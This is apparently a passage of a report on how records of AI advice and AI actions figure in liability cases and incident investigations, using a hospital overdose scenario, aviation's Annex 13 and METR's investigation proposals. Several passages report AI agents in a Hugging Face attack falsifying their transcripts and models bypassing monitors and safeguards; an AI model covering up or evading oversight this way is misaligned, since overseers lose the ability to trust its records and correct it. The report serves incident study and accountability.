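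A record of the exchange is most useful for establishing whether the reply contained a warning. Without one, a court may rely on what the system usually writes. In Heppner's case, the government asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Rakoff cited this reply as evidence that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, but Heppner may have seen a different reply. The doctors in the bromide case had the same problem when they asked ChatGPT their own question.

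This probably made no difference to the outcome, since Rakoff thought it decisive that Claude was not a lawyer. But it could matter a great deal in a dispute over a dose. The maker might show that its system warns about poor kidney function in 99 of every 100 such conversations. The nurse could still have received a reply without the warning, and only the stored exchange would show whether she did.

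### Who answers for the dose

If the model sets the pump, the obvious defendants are the hospital that used the system and the company that made it. The family may also blame the engineer or manager who let it run unsupervised, but that person's employer would usually have to pay. If the model only gives written advice, the family can still sue the hospital and the company, but both can blame the nurse.

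The record can help the system's maker shift blame to the nurse who used it. She typed in the patient's kidney results herself, so she cannot easily deny knowing about them. The maker can say that a trained professional had everything she needed to spot the error, and that the system gave her a recommendation to check. Her best answer may be that the hospital told staff to use the system and gave them no time to check it, but the record of the exchange will not include the hospital's instructions or the workload that night.

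Suppose the reply had told her to leave the rate at 2.0 and call a doctor, but she raised it to 4.0 because the patient was in severe pain. The same type of record would then be evidence that she ignored a warning. She may have had a good reason, such as a doctor's instruction over the phone, but unless someone wrote it down at the time, the court would be comparing a clear written warning with her later explanation.

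The nurse can therefore be blamed for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice. Courts also see few of the decisions she got right, because people seldom sue when she rejects a dangerous recommendation or follows a sound one. A judge or jury who sees only the case that went wrong may conclude that she should have trusted the system more, or less, without learning how often her judgement had protected patients. A hospital that kept records of her decisions could show the court those other cases.

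Companies already use this division of roles to defend themselves. Axon pointed to the officer's approval of AI-drafted police reports, and OpenAI pointed to its terms of use in the bromide case. Neither statement is a court ruling on liability, but Heppner's case shows that a judge may give weight to a general disclaimer even when the question is what a particular user was trying to do.

How much this matters to the injured person depends on whether they were also the reader. The patient on the ward never saw the reply. If the court blames the nurse, the hospital that employs her will normally have to pay, so the patient can still be compensated. The hospital and the vendor can argue about who bears the cost. The man who ate sodium bromide was both reader and victim. If he sued, any fault assigned to him could reduce his compensation or defeat his claim, and no employer would make up the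 difference.

Many legal systems also make the manufacturer of a defective product pay for injuries without proof that the manufacturer was careless. A family could fairly easily argue that software is defective if it sends a dangerous command to a pump. The maker of a system that only gives written advice could argue that it supplied information, like the publisher of a textbook with a misprint, and that the nurse decided what to do with it. The family could reply that a textbook does not calculate a dose from one patient's weight and kidney results, and that the fault lay in the software that did.

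Even if the court accepted that the system was a product, the family would need more than the reply to prove a defect. The stored prompt could rule out the possibility that the nurse had typed the wrong weight, but not that the error came from an outdated note about half-strength syringes in the account's memory. Responsibility for that note might lie with someone other than the maker, such as whoever should have updated it when the pharmacy changed its stock. The family would have to get the hidden inputs from the vendor, and would need them just as much if the model had set the pump itself.

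A written record of an AI's advice makes it easier to establish what the reader was told, which helps a claim against the reader or their employer more than a claim against the AI's maker. A claim against the maker is simpler when the system sets a dose itself than when it advises a nurse, because no person at the bedside chose the dose. The maker of a system that only gives written advice is in the strongest position when the exchange survives without the system's hidden inputs, because the court can then examine the nurse's decision closely but has little evidence about the maker's decisions.

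## Using the records to learn from incidents

If the night nurse explains honestly why she set the pump to 4.0, the hospital can use her account to prevent another overdose, but the family's lawyers may be able to use it against her. She may tell an inquiry less if she expects that. Aviation has long had the same problem with pilots, and it responds by separating the investigation into causes from the proceedings that decide blame.

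### Accident investigation without blame

The rule is in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes paragraph 3.1, which makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the thirteenth edition, keeps that objective.

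Courts can still decide liability, but according to ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), they must do so in separate proceedings. ICAO also defines the "causes" of an accident so that naming one does not imply that anyone was at fault. The BEA could therefore list the crossbars among the factors that might explain the crash of flight 447 without deciding who was liable.

Under paragraph 5.12, a country that investigates an accident may not release certain records for any purpose other than investigating accidents unless an authority it has designated decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and later ones. ICAO calls this decision the *balancing test*. An older version of the paragraph covers only the disclosure of records, while the newer wording, which the pilots' federation IFALPA quotes, also covers their use. This could matter once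 a transcript has leaked.

The protection does not cover everything investigators collect:

| Record | Protected in an accident investigation? | ICAO's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice and image recordings | Yes | Crews who do not trust the protection may speak less freely |
| Statements to investigators | Yes | Witnesses may have expected that nobody would use their words against them |
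| Flight data | No | Other rules protect it in routine operations |
| Radio messages broadcast publicly | No | They are already public |
| Final report | No | It is published to prevent accidents, though ICAO objects to courts using its analysis to assign blame |

On the ward, the action log is closest to flight data, which has no such protection. The nurse's question is more like the cockpit voice recording, because she wrote it in her own words while working. The AI system's reply is harder to classify because it is a machine's output, like the position of the crossbars, but may repeat half of her question and make little sense without the rest. Under rules like aviation's, there would therefore be a stronger case for keeping an advice record confidential than an action log, and people outside the inquiry might find the advice record harder to obtain.

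Even in aviation the protection is uneven. IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* points out that ICAO has never defined "cockpit voice recordings". Some countries protect recordings made in a cockpit on any device, while most protect only those from installed equipment. A hospital would similarly have to decide whether to protect the record when a nurse consults a chatbot on her own phone. In *Access to CVR Data for Maintenance Purposes* (2017), IFALPA also complained that people still used voice recordings for other purposes, even in countries that had written Annex 13 fully into their law.

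### Whether AI advice should have similar protection

The argument for protecting records of AI advice is that people will otherwise keep their questions out of them. A nurse who expects lawyers to read her questions may ask a colleague instead, use a chatbot the hospital cannot see, or delete the conversation. The hospital then loses its best chance to find out if the system recommends dangerous doses. ICAO similarly argues that witnesses would become reluctant to speak openly if their statements were used against them.

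ICAO's argument is a prediction about behaviour, but the earlier cases give it some support. Axon avoided storing first drafts of police reports because of what police and prosecutors might have to disclose, and METR's concern about companies' future cooperation influenced its report on the Hugging Face attack. Both examples involve organisations, though, and an individual such as a nurse on a night shift may not be thinking about lawsuits.

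The nurse can open a different app, whereas a pilot can say less in the cockpit but can't easily fly an airliner that has no recorder. In that respect, the case for protection is stronger for AI advice than for cockpit conversation.

On the other hand, nurses keep writing in charts even though a court may read them, because it is part of the job. Confidentiality also wouldn't fix every poor record. The doctors in Riyadh who typed "CCCC" to get past an alert were probably short of time rather than afraid of a lawsuit.

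### What victims could lose

Protecting the advice record could deprive the patient's family of the evidence they need most, because only the stored exchange would show whether the reply contained a warning. ICAO acknowledges a similar pressure in aviation, where people seeking compensation for victims increasingly ask accident investigators for evidence.

Its solution is to protect some of the evidence and leave the rest available. Courts can still use factual information, but investigators should not have to give opinions there. Lawyers who want a record that exists elsewhere should get it from its original source. In the ward case, this would let the family obtain the pump's data and the patient's chart while keeping the nurse's interview with the inquiry confidential.

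It is harder to decide whether to protect the exchange itself. If the rule protects only the inquiry's copy, the family can demand the original from the hospital, and the nurse has little reason to feel safer. If it protects the original too, the family loses the best evidence of what the system told the nurse. A reasonable compromise would leave the exchange available to a court, because it shows what the system contributed, and protect what staff tell the inquiry afterwards, because those interviews depend most on trust.

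A decision record falls between the two. It is the record the inquiry is most likely to lack, and the family's lawyers would want it too. The nurse might even want the court to see it, if it shows that she checked the dose carefully. A balancing test would suit such records better than a fixed rule, although she could not know the result in advance.

Protection would also need exceptions. ICAO's legal guidance, which SKYbrary reproduces, permits them where the evidence points to intentional damage, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also permits them where the information is necessary for justice and the benefit of releasing it outweighs the harm to future reporting. If a vendor knew that its system recommended overdoses and kept selling it, the first exception could apply.

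There is less reason to protect the vendor than the nurse, because the law can require a company to keep its logs but cannot make a frightened employee remember or explain everything.

### Running the model again

A record of advice can help prevent future incidents in a way that a witness statement cannot, because investigators can use it to rerun the exchange. If they have everything the model received at 02:10, they can send the same input to the same model. With the original seed, they may be able to reproduce the reply the nurse received, and with new seeds they can estimate how often the model gives a dangerous reply.

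Suppose each run has a probability p of producing the harmful reply, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once, the investigators need:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If p is 2%, the formula gives 148.3, so they need 149 runs. The table gives the number for other rates.

| Share of runs with the harmful reply | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
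|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A vendor that reruns the nurse's question once and gets a safe answer has therefore learned very little. If the fault occurs in 2% of answers, a single rerun will give a safe answer 98 times in 100. If 149 reruns all give safe answers, the rate is probably below 2%, but the fault may still be there.

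The same caution applies after a repair. If the vendor's fix only halved the rate of dangerous answers, from 2% to 1%, a test of 149 runs would still have about a 22% chance of producing none. A hospital that asks the system thousands of dosing questions a month would then keep receiving dangerous answers, even though the system had apparently passed its test.

Replay is more informative when investigators change the input. They could run the question 100 times with the stored note about half-strength syringes and 100 times without it. If the model usually recommends 4.0 with the note and 2.0 without it, they have found why the dose doubled. The hospital could then correct the note and check other accounts for similar ones, without having to decide whether the nurse should have caught the error.

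### Why actions are harder to replay

An agent's first command is about as easy to replay as a written reply, provided the log contains the model's full input. Later steps are harder because the agent may give a different command in the rerun. If it originally set the pump to 4.0 but sets it to 3.0 in the rerun, the log has no pump response to 3.0, so investigators must get one from a test pump or a simulation. If the agent then checks the patient's breathing before acting again, they also need a simulated patient.

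Investigators therefore have to restore the environment as well as the model. In the attack on Hugging Face, the environment included hundreds of other agents and another company's live servers, which no investigator could return to their earlier state.

So the advantage of text over action depends on how many steps the agent took. It is small for the ward's agent, which gave one command and later read the result. The advantage also shrinks when a writing system searches the web before answering, because a page may have changed since. An investigator can rerun the model but can't repeat the nurse's original response to its advice. Other nurses could read the same reply in an exercise, but they would know that no patient was at risk.

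Another advantage of text is that a system limited to writing it cannot edit its stored record, whereas some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. An October entry in METR's *Updates* (2026) argues that developers should treat the tools that monitor AI systems as critical to security, because models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### What makes replay impossible

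Replay fails when part of the input is missing, as it was for the doctors in the bromide case. It can also fail under a zero-retention agreement if the customer has kept no copy. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases.

The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI locked away the one that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and companies withdraw older models as new ones replace them. The reader's copy of the exchanges is a great advantage in court, but a hospital cannot replay them without the model. Unless it runs the model on its own machines, it would need a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions available to investigators for as long as the records last.

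A change in the settings is harder to notice because the system still answers. The vendor may have changed the system prompt, the temperature or the code around the model while keeping the product's name. If investigators run the changed system 149 times and get no dangerous reply, they cannot tell whether the fault was rare or the change removed it.

Some of what investigators need is commercially sensitive, including the scaffolding code and the model's internal workings. Ezell's group suggests that companies let investigators use the model on company premises, or through a special interface with technical support. Either arrangement would give access to a system that writes text as easily as to an agent.

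### What incident databases collect

Most organisations will never replay an incident themselves and have to learn from reports of incidents elsewhere. The public databases are poorly suited to this. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw their incidents from news articles. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that the data in these databases does not include the activity logs, details of the system or information about its tools that an investigator would want.

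Entries based on news reports can group together failures that need different repairs. Ezell's group cites an example from Paeth and colleagues of two similar crashes involving the same kind of self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking led to one and a misidentified stop sign led to the other, but a database without that detail could put both under the same heading. Similarly, two hospital wards could report that an AI system recommended twice the right dose, one because a nurse entered a weight in pounds instead of kilograms and the other because a stored note was out of date. A developer who knew only that both doses were doubled would not know whether to fix the entry form or the system's memory.

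News coverage also favours harm that is unusual or dramatic. The bromide case became news because bromide poisoning is now rare, while a slight overdose of a common painkiller would probably go unreported. Near misses, where a nurse discards bad advice without telling anyone, are even less likely to appear.

Companies may hold far larger collections of near misses. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and safeguards. According to its sources, most of the results were not public and the incidents had caused no known tangible harm. Outsiders can learn from these incidents only if the companies share them.

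Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute spoke at a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposed a mandatory repository, under federal oversight, of validated first-hand reports that could be investigated. She also suggested an anonymous reporting channel, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of retaliation, and a register of AI systems that would be in place before anything went wrong. These were her own ideas, not government policy.

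The first two proposals partly conflict. Removing the nurse's name, the time and the account protects her, but it also makes it harder for an investigator to find the original exchange and the note in the account's memory. A trusted body could hold the conversation's identifier separately and use it only when a report needed further investigation.

### Reporting harm that passes through a person

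A reporting scheme designed around machines that act might miss harm from advice, because a person always takes the last step. European law appears to avoid this gap. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, reads the Act's definition as covering indirect harm, such as an injury that follows when a physician relies on a system's incorrect analysis. On that reading, the overdose on the ward would count if the system was high-risk, even though the nurse set the pump. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also includes harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly".

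The provider still has to find out about the incident. A company whose agent controls a pump may see how the pump responds, but a company that only supplies advice may hear nothing after it replies. Unless the hospital reports what happened, the company has only its record of the advice and no reason to investigate.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has issued it. The main duties for high-risk systems have since been postponed, which also makes it less certain how soon many of these reports will arrive.

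Unlike Annex 13, the European scheme does not separate learning from blame. The European Commission lists both early detection of risks and accountability as aims of the same reporting duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that this accountability extends to some degree to users as well as providers. Companies that fear the consequences may report as little as the law allows, for the reason ICAO gives about witnesses.

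The Commission has a separate reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the template's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a company's lawyers, but it is much weaker than the protection for a cockpit recording, because it does not by itself stop anyone from using the facts in the report against the company.

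In the United States, companies can largely choose whether to report AI incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the attack on Hugging Face was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies did not have to report such events (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). He wants Congress to make reporting mandatory.

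### The access METR asked for

Outsiders can learn from a report that something happened, but finding the cause can take much more. On 28 July 2026, the day before its first visit to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

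The researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, or the environments where the incident took place, and interviews with staff. They would search the training data with AI classifiers to find out, for example, how often the model had behaved the same way during training. For a more thorough study, METR suggested *ablation* tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

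METR wanted this access because even a perfect log would not show whether an agent would have gone further in slightly different circumstances, whether a particular round of training rewarded the behaviour, or whether the company's planned repair would remove the cause. Answering the first question requires new runs. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggested first releasing basic facts from a narrower one.

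METR didn't have this access in the Hugging Face investigation. It could describe in detail what the agents did, but it had much less to say about how to stop other models from doing the same.

These requests concern agents, but most apply equally well to written advice. If a model doubled a dose because its training rewarded confident answers over cautious ones, investigators would have to study the training, whichever version of the ward they were investigating.

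Companies have since offered outsiders more access, on terms the companies largely set. METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has promised to give *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company, access comparable to an employee's. It named Accenture as the first. But Accenture already has a business partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

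OpenAI announced in November 2026 that METR and three other research groups would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Apollo Research, one of the groups, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff the researchers interview. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from the announcements themselves.

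Aircraft accident investigators have a stronger position. ICAO recommends that national law give them immediate and unrestricted access to all relevant evidence, without requiring consent from a court or another authority. Practice can fall short of this. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO decided to tighten Annex 13 after doubts about whether some recent investigations could proceed independently.

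A hospital investigating one overdose has far less influence over an AI company than METR does. Its best chance to secure the hidden inputs, the old model version and the vendor's cooperation is before it buys the system, when it can still require them in the contract.
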